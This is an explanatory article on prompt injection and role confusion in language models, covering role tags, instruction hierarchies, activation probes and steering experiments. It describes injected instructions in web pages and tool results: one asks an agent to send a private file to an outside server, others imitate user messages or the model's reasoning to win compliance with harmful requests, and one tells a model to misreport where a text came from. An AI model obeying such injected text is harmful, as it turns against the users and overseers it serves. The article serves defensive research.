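# How consistently language models track who is speaking across input channels

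## How a language model is told who is speaking

A language model is a program that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. A chatbot is a language model wrapped in ordinary software, and an agent is a chatbot that can also use tools to run code, open web pages, read files and send messages. The software gives the model standing rules from the company that offers the product, the user's requests, results from web pages and databases, and the model's own earlier output in the conversation. All of this text reaches the model as one sequence, and the model has to infer from that sequence who or what each part came from.

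These sources have different levels of authority. A user may tell an assistant to send an email, but a web page the assistant reads may not. When a model follows text from a source with little authority as if it came from one with more, security researchers call it prompt injection. These attacks raise the more general question of whether a model tracks who is speaking in one consistent way across all channels, or judges each channel separately, using wording and position. If the tracking is consistent, a defence learned on web pages should also work for saved memories and messages from other agents. Otherwise, each channel needs its own defence and test.

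### One sequence of tokens

Suppose a public library runs an assistant on its website, and a reader asks when the reading room closes on Saturday. The reader's screen shows three lines: the question, a note that the assistant is checking the opening hours, and the answer.

When the model starts its answer, its input is much longer than what the reader sees on the screen. It opens with the library's standing instructions and a description of each tool the assistant may use. Next come the question, the model's reasoning that it needs the opening-hours page, and its request to fetch that page. The fetched page follows, with its menus, cookie notice, events calendar and, somewhere in the middle, Saturday's hours. Nothing in this string corresponds to the boxes and colours that separate the parts on the screen.

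A person can tell her own thoughts from someone else's speech because the two reach her differently, but a language model receives both as text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) draws this contrast using a chat in which Claude, Anthropic's model, looks up the day of the week. Apart from its weights, the numbers fixed by training, the model has only the string of text that contains the chat. If someone removes an exchange from that string, the model has no record of it, and if someone rewrites one of the model's earlier replies, the model has only the new version.

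Software supplies the missing structure with role tags, which are special markers around a stretch of text that label it as system, developer, user, assistant, reasoning or tool. The fixed pattern in which tags and text alternate is called the chat template, and its format varies between models. In the library's case, the standing instructions go under a system or developer tag, the question under a user tag, the reasoning under its own tag, and the entire web page under a tool tag.

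Users of a hosted product, including attackers, cannot write these tags. The provider inserts them before the text reaches the model and, as Ye and colleagues describe, cleans up whatever the user types, so somebody who types out the reasoning marker to Claude adds only ordinary characters to the string. (Anyone who runs an open model on their own machine can write any tags they like.) The model may not rely on the tags, though, because the string contains other evidence about who wrote what. Commands sound like something a user would write, rambling plans sound like reasoning, and rules usually come first. These cues mostly agree with the tags, so a model that relied on them would usually do as well as one that read the tags. A surface cue that a model uses in place of the real source is called a shortcut.

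### From formatting habit to chain of command

Role tags began as a way to format prompts, not as a security boundary. Ye and colleagues trace them to about 2020 and GPT-3, an OpenAI model that continued whatever text it was given. Given the question "What is one plus one?", it might produce another sum, because the text could plausibly be a list of sums. People therefore learned to write prompts as a dialogue, with "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" at the end. The model had been trained on plenty of written dialogue, so an answer became the most likely continuation. With ChatGPT, in 2022, software began adding the labels automatically. Developers then added a tool tag, at first for the results of simple function calls and later for everything an agent reads from the outside world. They also added a tag for the private working of reasoning models.

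A separate tag for reasoning lets developers train and display it differently from the final answer. The answer should be short and clean, but the reasoning needs room to explore and backtrack, which a reward for concise answers would discourage. The line between user and assistant text is also useful in training, because developers train the model to read the user's words but not to predict them. Ye and colleagues point out that the same few tags now carry signals about trust, where attacks may come from, the persona the model should keep up and how polished its writing should be. Developers began using the tags to mark authority only after the tags already had several other uses.

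OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, states that every message in a conversation has a role field, which the application sets and the model cannot. The field records the source of the message and determines how much authority the message has when instructions conflict.

### The channels and the tags they borrow

A channel is a route by which text enters the model's input; some researchers call it a surface. There are more channels than tags. The table lists the common channels, with the tag each one's text usually arrives under and the authority that text has under OpenAI's 2025 rules.

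| Channel | Usual tag | Default authority |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | system | system level (in OpenAI's scheme, only OpenAI writes here) |
| Application developer's instructions | developer | developer level |
| User's message | user | user level |
| Model's earlier replies | assistant | none |
| Model's reasoning | reasoning | no separate entry |
| Tool result | tool | none |
| Retrieved document or file | tool, or user if someone pastes it in | none, provided the model treats it as quoted |
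| Tool description | system or developer | that of the surrounding message, unless quoted |
| Saved memory | system, developer or tool | depends on the tag and on quotation |
| Another agent's message | tool or user | none, or user level |

Retrieved documents, tool descriptions, memories and other agents' messages have no tags of their own, so which tag they get depends on how a programmer built the application. When two agents work together, the coordinator commonly gets its helper's report as a tool result, while the helper gets the coordinator's orders as a user message. The same sentence then has a user's authority if the coordinator sends it and no authority if the helper does. The programmer may intend this difference, but neither tag records that an agent wrote the sentence.

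Even a channel with its own tag can carry text from more than one source, which the table doesn't show. OpenAI uses the user role for what end users send and also as a "catch-all" for other material that the model is supposed to see. Developers can also submit assistant messages that the model didn't write. In these cases, a model that read every tag correctly would still be wrong about where the text came from.

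### Provenance, authority and credibility

Provenance is where a piece of text actually came from. Authority is how far instructions from that source may direct the model, and credibility is how far the source's statements deserve belief. A calculator's output is about as credible as anything in a conversation, but if it included a line telling the assistant to delete a file, the assistant should still not delete it. Users often have more authority than credibility, since they set the task but may be wrong about the date. A search result can be better evidence about this week's news than the user's memory, but it has no authority to change what the user asked for.

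The same tool tag covers every tool result, from a calculator's output to an unfamiliar web page. Yet OpenAI asks its models to trust some tool results more than others. An AGENTS.md file (a file of instructions that programmers leave for coding agents) in the current project directory is likely to be more trustworthy than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves no trust. To rank them, the model has to consider which tool call returned the text and how much the user probably knows about it.

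To identify sources well, a model has to use context as well as tags. This isn't a fault in itself, but it matters who controls the context. The writer of a file in the downloads folder chooses all of its wording but can't easily alter the model's own record of having opened it there.

### The instruction hierarchy as a rule

The instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of a model's instructions to determine which the model should follow when they conflict. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models to respect this ranking, credits Wallace and colleagues (2024) with introducing it. The original order, from highest to lowest priority, was system, user, tool. OpenAI has since added the developer between system and user.

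Guo and colleagues write the ranking as a procedure on sets. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible responses. Go through the roles from the top down, and let $C_i$ be the set of responses that would satisfy role $i$. Then

$B_i = B_{i-1} \cap C_i$ if that intersection contains anything, and $B_i = B_{i-1}$ if it is empty.

At each step, the model keeps only the responses that also satisfy the next role's demand. If there are none, it skips that demand and keeps the responses it had.

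In the library example, suppose the developer's instructions are to answer in English and never to give out a staff member's private number. The reader asks for the reading room's Saturday closing time in one sentence. The fetched page gives the time as six o'clock and also contains an instruction for AI assistants to reply only in Spanish. The developer's instructions narrow $B_0$ to English replies without private numbers, and the reader's request narrows the set further to single sentences that state the closing time. None of these is in Spanish, so applying the page's instruction would leave no replies. The model therefore skips that instruction and answers in English that the reading room closes at six, using the page only as evidence of the closing time. If the reader had asked for the librarian's private number instead, the model would have skipped that request and chosen some other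 English reply, perhaps a refusal with the front desk's number.

One problem with the rule is that it treats everything a role asks for as a single set. Taken literally, it would mean that a reader who asks for the closing time and the private number in one message gets neither, because no permitted reply satisfies both requests. A sensible fix is to consider each instruction separately. OpenAI's Model Spec describes this process, in which the model collects candidate instructions and filters out the ones that do not apply.

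The other gap is more serious, because the formula lets a tool result add any demand that doesn't conflict with anything above it. If the page's line instead asked assistants to mention the library's gift shop, an English sentence could give the closing time and mention the shop. The intersection would not be empty, so the formula requires the model to comply. The Model Spec closes this gap by giving tool results no authority, so their demands don't count unless someone higher up allows them. In a similar example from OpenAI, a web page asks visiting models to put a certain link in their answer, and the correct behaviour is to leave it out, even though nobody had forbidden links. A model could therefore follow the formula exactly and still break the published policy, and a test that consisted only of conflicts would miss it.

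### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's full order has six levels. Root rules come first. They come only from the Model Spec, and no message can override them. System, developer and user instructions follow, then guidelines, which are defaults that context can override. The last level has no authority and includes assistant and tool messages, quoted text, file attachments and images. The model should treat any instruction it finds there as information.

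However, developers and users can delegate their authority to other text. In one example, a developer quotes a customer's communication preferences and tells the model to follow them only on style. The preferences include a thank-you line at the end of every reply and whatever shipping discounts the customer wants. The correct reply includes the thank-you and refuses free shipping. Delegation can also be implicit, as when a programmer asks for a new feature and expects the assistant to follow the project's AGENTS file. For instructions in tool results, OpenAI wants the model to ignore those that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask. In the remaining cases, it should make its best guess and flag the assumption prominently. The model should still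 use this judgement when authority has been delegated. If a user sends the assistant to a company wiki for new security procedures and the page includes an instruction to disable two-factor authentication, the assistant should stop and check.

The hardest case is pasted text with no markings to separate it from the user's own words. Suppose a user pastes in an article and asks for a summary, and the article ends with a line about searching the user's mailbox. The user tag is accurate because the user did send the text. OpenAI asks the model to infer where the pasted part begins and treat it as if it were in quotation marks, but acknowledges that without formatting the distinction can be "extremely difficult". The policy therefore requires the model to infer the source from the content, which is the kind of inference an attacker tries to steer.

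OpenAI has since revised the document, publishing a new version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values, among them faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged, though manipulation by third parties is now a separate category of risk. The change most relevant to sources is a new section on context, covering memories, earlier conversations, files and tool results. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German trade site KIberblick, summarises this section. The model should keep what the user said apart from what it inferred, and a preference inferred from context may never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher level. For example, a saved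 note that a user likes short answers may record either the user's request or the model's guess.

Anthropic relies less on a ranking of authority. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) aims to give Claude such a thorough understanding of its situation that it could construct the rules itself, and could also act well where rules would fail. It names three "principals" whose needs Claude has to balance: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its interface, and the end users. A web page, document or tool result is not a principal, so an instruction inside one seems to matter only through what a principal would want done about it. This is close to OpenAI's "no authority" but leaves more to judgement. Anthropic also allows for supplementary guidelines on particular matters, including tool integrations.

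The Model Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, but OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not yet fully reflect it. One reason it gives is that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in situations that training did not cover. OpenAI also tries to keep internal token formats out of the Spec. The Spec therefore covers what a model should do with a tool result but not how the model should recognise one.

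### Why a model obeys the wrong text

Suppose the library's assistant does reply in Spanish. It may have internally treated the line on the page as user text because the line reads like something a user would type. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion and measure it with role probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to estimate which tag a token appears to be under. But the model may also have identified the line as tool text and followed it anyway, regardless of any ranking, because the request looked harmless or helpful. Or it may never have learned a ranking for that source. For example, a developer may train on conflicts between system and user messages but never include a saved memory or a note from another agent. The model can then identify such text correctly and still have no settled policy for it.

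The reader gets the same Spanish sentence in every case, so behaviour alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but they call for different remedies. Marking sources more clearly does little for a model that identifies the source correctly but follows the instruction anyway, and more training on conflicting instructions may do little for one that cannot distinguish a web page from a user. Another possibility to rule out first is that the task was too hard. Guo and colleagues warn that a model may break a higher-priority instruction simply because it was hard to carry out. They therefore keep the underlying tasks in their training set easy, so that a failure reflects the conflict.

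### Perceiving the source and recognising the attack

Good behaviour is ambiguous too, because a model can resist an injection in two ways. Ye and colleagues take this distinction from Wang and colleagues (2025). With role perception, the model identifies the command as part of tool text, which has no authority to give instructions, so the wording of the command makes no difference. With attack memorisation, the model recognises the command because it resembles attacks it has seen before, so this defence fails when an attack is phrased in a new way.

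On a fixed benchmark, a model that reliably perceives the source of text can look the same as one that resists injections some other way. The difference shows when attackers can adapt. Ye and colleagues cite human red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) who got frontier models of late 2025, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, to follow injected instructions in nearly 100% of attempts, although the same models scored almost perfectly on standard injection benchmarks. A later paper, from May 2026, found failure rates of 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% for GPT-5.4 against a set of automated attacks. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, and the leading developers now test mainly with attacks that adapt. The gap between the benchmark and red-team results is good evidence that the high benchmark scores did not come from reliable perception of the source. It is weaker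 evidence that perception was missing, because a persistent attacker can also persuade a model that has correctly identified the text as a web page.

Guo and colleagues describe a similar problem in training. A model that learns to refuse whenever it sees a password will pass every test in which a user tries to extract one, without tracking who is asking. A harmless version of the task, in which the higher-ranking message states that the password is not confidential, can reveal this problem because the model still refuses.

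### Three tests of a unified sense of source

If a model used a single representation of who is speaking across all input channels, there should be evidence of it in the model's internals, its behaviour and what it learns.

A model that tracks who is speaking should have an internal signal that changes with the true source of the text and with nothing else. The signal should differ when the same sentence appears in a user's message and in a web page, but it should be the same for a command and a casual remark from the same web page. It should also affect the model's behavior, since a probe may accurately identify the source from activations that have no effect on whether the model complies with an instruction.

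A model should behave the same way toward sources with equal authority. If nobody has delegated anything to a web page, a calendar entry or a downloaded file, an instruction in any of them should have the same very small chance of being followed. An experimenter has to hold delegation fixed, since a model may be right to obey an AGENTS file more than a web page. A model that obeyed every instruction from anywhere would also treat these sources equally, so the comparison needs a source that does have authority, where the same instruction should succeed.

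In learning, the test is whether training on one channel also protects a channel left out of the training, which is called cross-channel transfer. For example, a model trained to disregard instructions in web pages can be tested with instructions in its saved memories. If the model learned that material of this standing has no authority to instruct it, the protection should carry over wherever it can recognise such material, but if it learned what attacks on web pages look like, the protection should be limited to web pages. A convincing test has to change the wording along with the channel, because an attack repeated word for word may fail merely because the model recognises the wording.

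## What a model's internal activations show about the speaker

As a model processes text, each layer computes a few thousand numbers for every token. These numbers, called activations, hold the information the model has computed so far about the token and the text before it.

To find out whether the activations contain a certain piece of information, such as who is speaking, researchers usually use a linear probe. They collect activations from text whose label they know, for example French or English, and fit a classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If the sum separates the labels on new text, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and a token's score depends on how far it lies along that direction. With several labels, the probe has one set of weights for each and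 turns the sums into probabilities:

$P(r \mid h) = \dfrac{\exp(w_r \cdot h + b_r)}{\sum_s \exp(w_s \cdot h + b_s)}$

Here $h$ is the token's activation vector, $r$ is one of the roles, and $w_r$ and $b_r$ are the fitted weights and offset for that role. Each token's probabilities always add up to 100% across the roles the probe was fitted on, even if the token has no role.

### How the role probes work

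Ordinary conversations would be poor training data for a probe that detects roles. The style of the text usually matches its role tag, so a probe could label nearly everything correctly by recognising questions and plans. Researchers couldn't use that probe to test whether a model identifies roles by tags or by style, because the probe itself would respond to style.

Ye and colleagues therefore started with text that belongs to no role. For each model, they took 250 passages of web text, each up to 1,024 tokens long, and made five copies of each passage, one each in system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags. Because only the tags differ between copies, the probe can learn only how a tag changes the activations of the words inside it. They excluded the tags' own activations from the training data.

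The researchers also controlled for position. In many models, the assistant's turn starts with reasoning, followed by the answer, so a probe could identify an answer by its distance from the start of the turn. To prevent this, the researchers put random filler of varying length in the reasoning block before each answer, and matching filler at the beginning of the other copies.

The resulting scores have names such as "CoTness" (from chain of thought, the model's written reasoning), "Userness" and "Toolness". A Userness of 80% means the probe gives an 80% probability that the token is under a user tag. Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it worked on new web text and identified the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations not seen in training.

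### One conversation under three sets of tags

In the first experiment, Ye and colleagues gave a short conversation about growing tomatoes to gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and run. They presented the conversation first with its correct tags, then with no tags, and then with everything inside a single user tag. The table shows the average score of each kind of text for its original role.

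| Original role of the text | Correct tags | No tags | All tagged as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |

With correct tags, the probe works as intended, giving the user's words a reasoning score of only 3% and the assistant's 5%. The scores hardly change in the second column, where the tags are removed, which is surprising because the probe had learned only the effect of tags. In the third column, the reasoning is tagged as the user's, but its Userness is only 2%.

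Ye and colleagues conclude that "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" affect the same internal feature in the model. When the tag and the style conflict, the style has the stronger effect. The percentages describe where the activations fall among the probe's categories, not the model's confidence. The tags still have a small effect, since the user's own words score somewhat higher when all the text has a user tag.

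A larger test put style and tag in conflict, as a prompt injection does. The researchers took user messages from 200 public conversations, had each model write its own replies, and wrapped the whole exchange in tool tags. If the tags determined Userness, it would fall to about zero for the users' words.

| Model | Userness under user tags | Userness under tool tags | Toolness under tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
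| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Changing the tag lowered Userness by 3 to 12 percentage points. The models' own replies were affected even less, keeping 85% to 98% of their assistant reading when placed inside tool tags. A signal that tracked the true source would have changed with the tag.

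Position is the misleading cue for the system role. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, correctly tagged, 100 tokens in. Untagged text at the beginning scored close to 100% as system text, and the score fell steadily from there. The real system prompt scored about 5%. Every tag appeared at the same positions in the probe's training data, so this pattern must come from the model rather than the probe. It may explain why moving an instruction between the system and user tags often has no effect, and it agrees with work on position shortcuts in fine-tuned models. However, the researchers tested only one model, and they note that developers train models on system prompts in very different ways.

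### From the probe's reading to the model's behaviour

A misleading reading matters only if the model's behaviour matches it. To test this, Ye and colleagues had a gpt-oss-20b agent summarise web pages that contained an instruction to send a private file to an outside server. They placed the same instruction in 212 different frames, which attributed the text to the user, a tool or the assistant, or gave no hint of a role. They applied the probe only to the words of the instruction, not to the frame.

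Frames that named the user made up 24% of the set and all of the top 5% by Userness. Stating plainly who was speaking changed how the model internally represented the words that followed. Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest.

Perhaps naming the user makes an instruction more effective for some other reason, and Userness merely registers that the frame named the user. Ye and colleagues checked this with a regression that includes both:

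$\log \dfrac{p}{1-p} = -2.16 + 6.01\,U + 0.84\,D_{\text{user}} - 0.64\,D_{\text{tool}}$

$p$ is the probability of success, $U$ is Userness on a scale from 0 to 1, and each $D$ is 1 if the frame declares that role and 0 otherwise. For frames that declare the assistant, which are the baseline, the equation gives about a 10% chance of success when Userness is 0 and about 70% when it is 0.5. Declaring the user has the same effect as raising Userness by 0.14. The probe's reading therefore predicts success well beyond what the declared role does.

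In the other experiment, on reasoning in chat, models relied on text that imitated their reasoning as if it were their own. Rewording that text while keeping its argument cut the success rate of harmful requests from 61% to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, the imitations scored 79% as reasoning on average, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning and 29% for the reworded versions. Across 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% in the lowest-scoring group to 90% in the highest-scoring group.

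This second result is weaker than it looks because the 626 attempts pool the imitations with their reworded versions. The two kinds of text differ greatly in both score and success, so that difference alone would produce a steep rise. The agent experiment is better evidence because its instruction never changed.

### Changing the activations and leaving the text alone

The probe's reasoning score could still predict compliance without causing it, just as a thermometer identifies a fever without causing it. Mogford, a professional red-teamer, raised this objection on the forum LessWrong after reproducing the main results on gpt-oss-20b with a single consumer graphics card. Steering tests this directly. An experimenter adds a multiple of a direction to the activations without changing the text. If the reasoning score causes compliance, raising it should raise the success rate.

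Mogford used 16 harmful questions, each with an imitation of the model's reasoning and a reworded version. Steering the reworded text along the role direction to a score of about 93% left its success rate at 25%, while imitations with the same score succeeded 75% of the time. Mogford initially claimed that this ruled out role confusion, but withdrew the claim after running a control. The control used a second direction, built from the difference between successful and refused attempts, which ought to change behaviour if any direction could. Steering refused attempts towards compliance took the success rate from 25% to 19%, and steering successful ones towards refusal took it from 75% to 62%. Steering had almost no effect on the model's decisions, so its failure along the role direction was uninformative.

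Mogford then tried patching, which replaces activations from one run with activations from another. Replacing the imitation's activations with the reworded text's at three layers cut success from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size cut it just as much. Patching was therefore too crude to test the idea, and steering had been too weak. Mogford still doubted that role confusion was the cause, because about 95% of the difference between the activations of the two kinds of text lay outside the probe's role directions, and within either kind of text, the score no longer predicted success. Neither observation is strong evidence, since both come from 16 questions and one model.

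Charles Ye, who comments on the forum as charlescye, agreed with most of this. He thinks the probe's direction measures the model's sense of role but doesn't cause its behaviour, much as a thermometer measures a real fever without causing it. His team's own steering results looked promising at first but proved unreliable. The causal claim rests instead on the design of the agent experiment, which he compares to instrumental variables in economics. Researchers who cannot set a variable directly look for something that shifts it and that they can vary freely, which here is the frame around the instruction. The model's compliance cannot have caused the probe's reading, because the reading is taken before the model writes anything. Any third factor that explained both would have to change with real role tags, respond to false claims about roles and influence compliance. Ye argues that such a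 factor would be the model's sense of role, or a part of it. He concedes that the chat experiment is less clean, because rewording changes many things at once.

The argument assumes that the frame affects compliance only through the model's sense of role, which is open to doubt. Framing an instruction as a user's message also makes it look like a task that still needs to be done, while framing it as a logged tool call makes it look finished. Whether looking unfinished is part of the user role or a competing explanation for compliance is partly a matter of definition. The regression does not settle this because it controls for the declared role but not for whether the task looks finished.

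Steering has since worked on gpt-oss-20b with a direction built in another way. The experimenters placed the same command after a false user label and after a false tool label, then used the average difference in its activations as the direction. Adding this difference to commands with a tool label raised the success rate from nearly zero to nearly 80%, with 50 attempts at each strength, and subtracting it from commands with a user label lowered the rate to almost zero. Random directions did not have this effect. This is strong evidence that the activations that distinguish user from tool influence whether the model follows a command. But because the direction comes from the two labels, it contains everything that the labels change, possibly including the impression that a task is waiting to be done.

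### Why one probe direction is not the role direction

Mogford's failed attempt and the later successful one used different directions for what is supposedly the same concept. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows how much the choice of direction can matter. Noël studied probes for evaluation awareness, a model's sense that someone is testing it. Researchers usually build these probes from the difference in average activations between prompts that announce a test and prompts that look like ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, combined them into 36 pairs and kept the task text the same in all of them.

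He compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Two directions from the same pair of prompts, fitted on different tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Two directions from different pairs had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. In one family of four models, changing the prompt pair reversed the correlation between the awareness score and model size, from +0.94 to −0.82.

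Noël did not test role probes, and his ten models have at most 7 billion parameters. Role probes also leave the experimenter fewer choices, since each model's official tags fix the wording. The experimenter still chooses the filler, the layer, the source of the neutral text and whether the probe sees single messages or whole conversations. A failed attempt to steer along one fitted direction therefore rules out only that direction, as Mogford himself notes. Comparisons between models are also doubtful, so Userness of 88% in gpt-oss-20b and 76% in Qwen3-30B-A3B does not necessarily mean that Qwen tracks tags better.

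### Telling instructions from data

A single user message can contain both a request and pasted material that the model should only read. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, tested whether models represent this difference. Each prompt was a single user message containing a command, such as a sum to calculate. Half asked the model to carry out the command, and half asked it to summarise a note that contained the command.

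The researchers wrote 1,440 such prompts and gave them to Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They put quotation marks around some of the commands. In the strictest test, the marks went with one kind of message in the probe's training data and with the other kind in the test data, so a probe relying on them would fail. They report AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random instruction above a random piece of data. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probes scored 0.92 on both models, while a classifier that saw only length, position, punctuation and formatting scored 0.51.

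So even small models represent whether a command is meant to be carried out, and formatting doesn't explain this. This is compatible with the role confusion results, since in both sets of experiments the activations change with how the surrounding words describe the command. Nothing here suggests that the models can distinguish Yu and colleagues' truthful wording from an attacker's false wording.

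Yu and colleagues then asked at which layers this signal can affect a decision. They used pairs of requests, one that called for a weather tool and one that called for a calculator, and moved part of the activations from one run into the other:

$h' = h + P\,(h^{D} - h)$

Here $h$ is the activation in the edited run, $h^{D}$ is the activation in the other run, and $P$ keeps only the part of their difference along the role direction. In Qwen, the edit never changed the choice of tool at layers 8 to 16, although a probe could already read the role there. At layers 18 to 22, the edit changed the choice in 82% to 98% of cases, while moving only the rest of the difference changed it in 4% to 7%.

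The direction must carry information about the model's next action as well as the speaker's role. Editing along it can switch the model from the calculator to the weather tool, even though both requests in a pair are genuine user instructions and they differ in which tool they need. This is consistent with the original prompts, since a message that asks for a calculation and one that asks for a summary also call for different actions. Yu and colleagues say the edit shows that the model is sensitive to changes along the direction, not how the unedited model reaches its decision.

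The role direction was much less effective against actual injections. The researchers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office work while some of the material it reads contains injected instructions. In AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace, attacks succeeded against Qwen about 35% of the time, and editing along the role direction barely changed that rate. Editing along a direction fitted to the difference between successful and failed attacks in the same workspace lowered it to 21%. Llama showed the same pattern.

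Their comparison of channels bears most directly on whether a model has one sense of source. Using a small set of 120 examples in Qwen, they found the part of the activations that identifies the channel and removed it. The probe still distinguished instructions from data almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.958, down from 0.972. The signal the probe uses therefore doesn't depend on the model's representation of which channel the text came from.

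The edits that reduced attacks depended on the channel. A direction learned on tool outputs cut the success of attacks there from 85% to 15% but had almost no effect on attacks through Slack messages or saved memories. A direction learned on memories cut memory attacks from 62% to 19% but did little for tool outputs. The model may have a common signal for instructions and data but act on it differently in each channel. Alternatively, the successful directions may capture what the attacks in each set have in common, which may have little to do with the source. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. In either case, an edit that works on web pages cannot be expected to protect the assistant's memory. The fixed direction also did not help against attackers who adapted to it. In Llama, their success rate went from 26.3% to 27.4%.

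### Making one source count for more

Developers may not need to fix how a model identifies who is speaking, because the software around the model already tracks where each piece of text came from. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses that information to change how much weight the model gives each of two conflicting instructions while it runs, without retraining it.

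The V-Steer method works on attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head produces a weighted sum, $o = \sum_t \alpha_t v_t$, where $v_t$ is a vector of information from token $t$ and $\alpha_t$ is the attention that token receives. V-Steer first processes the prompt once and calculates how much each of the two instructions contributes, through each head, to the first word of the answer. In heads where the lower-ranking instruction contributes more, V-Steer multiplies the higher-ranking instruction's vectors by $1+\gamma_+$ and the lower-ranking one's by $1-\gamma_-$. The model keeps these vectors in memory, so a single edit lasts for the whole answer.

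Zeng and colleagues tested conflicts between instructions, such as a system prompt that asks for English and a user who asks for French. On one version of the test, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in 6.6% of cases without V-Steer and 85.6% with it. Llama-3.1-70B went from 4.9% to 92.0%. Without V-Steer, adding a sentence to the system prompt to insist on the rule raised the rates to only 10.8% for the 8B model and 31.7% for the 70B model.

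These results rule out the possibility that the models broke the higher-ranking instruction because it was too hard, since the same models could follow it after a small edit. They provide little evidence about whether the models had recognised the source, because V-Steer is given the location and rank of both instructions. V-Steer also works when both instructions have the same role. When a single user message contained one demand from a chief executive and another from an intern, Llama-3.1-8B met the executive's demand in 42.1% of cases, and using V-Steer to reduce that demand's influence lowered this to 14.9%. The method can raise or lower the influence of any stretch of text. For a web page with one injected line, someone would first have to find the line, because reducing the influence of the entire page would presumably also weaken the information the user wanted from it.

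### Newer and larger models

Ye and colleagues probed four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, but the experiments that link the probe's reading to success used only the smallest, gpt-oss-20b. In their longer account, *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) write that every model they tested clearly separated user text from assistant text, but that fewer clearly separated reasoning, and that gpt-oss-20b was especially good at separating reasoning. The 85% figures for reasoning therefore come from a model on which the method works unusually well.

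Attempts to repeat the measurement on newer models have had mixed results. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) fitted the same kind of probes to recent Qwen and Gemma models and used the system score of untrusted text as a sign of prompt injection. In this exploratory analysis, the AUROCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.82, which is better than guessing but far from the clean separation in the tomato conversation.

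Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, got much better readings from Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B by changing the data used to train the probes. They trained the probes on entire, correctly tagged conversations in which every message consisted of random tokens. Such messages have no style or meaning, so a probe can only learn how the model represents a message's place in a conversation. The researchers then tested the probes on tool results that contained imitations of user messages and had misled the model at least once in eight tries. The probes caught more than 99% of them with no false alarms. Probes built using Ye and colleagues' method did clearly worse, even after the researchers picked the best of more than 100 versions for each model.

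This supports the idea of role confusion but lowers confidence in the exact percentages. In two newer models, parts of a tool result are represented in the activations as non-tool text specifically when the model goes on to obey them. The older probes detect the same pattern with more noise. The new probes detect only text that poses as another role, so they would miss an injection that works by persuasion while the model still represents it as web page text.

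Edelman and colleagues also asked the models who had sent each passage. At first the answers worked as well as the probes, because a model gave the wrong source exactly when the injection had succeeded. Then the researchers added a line to the injected text that told the model how to answer such questions. After that, asking exposed none of the injections in Gemma and 25% in Qwen, but the probes still flagged all of them. A model's answer about a source can therefore be wrong even when its activations reveal the injection. Developers have begun to use such signals, and Anthropic runs linear probes that flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5.

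Outside researchers cannot read the activations of closed models, so they rely on behaviour. Edelman and colleagues asked several closed models whether a message in a conversation was a tool result. In some conversations, the message's content suggested the wrong role. In others, the message contained random web text and imitation role markers made of ordinary characters. Gemini 3.6 Flash made almost no errors with misleading content but did make errors with the imitation markers, whereas GPT-5.4 made more errors with misleading content than with the markers. The results varied with the wording of the question, so they do not reliably rank the models. However, they suggest that models use other cues besides style in place of the real tags, and that the mix of cues differs between models.

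The two cues together worked against current systems. In AgentDojo's office tasks, the researchers compared how often a model did something when the user asked for it with how often it did the same thing when a tool result imitated the user's request. This comparison accounts for tasks that the model would refuse no matter who asked.

| Model | Request from the user | Imitated request in a tool result |
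|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

For three of these models, the imitation worked about as well as a real request. The test was more permissive than standard AgentDojo because the injected text could contain any characters. With tool results in the benchmark's usual format, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4 but failed on Claude Opus 5. In another common format, it succeeded on both models more than 80% as often as a real request.

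Nothing in the architecture of these models forces them to make this mistake. Only the provider can write the real marker at the start of a message, so a model just has to find the latest one and read the role after it. Edelman and colleagues prove that a network with two layers, far smaller than any of the models above, can do this. Their construction gives each message a score, positive for user and negative for tool:

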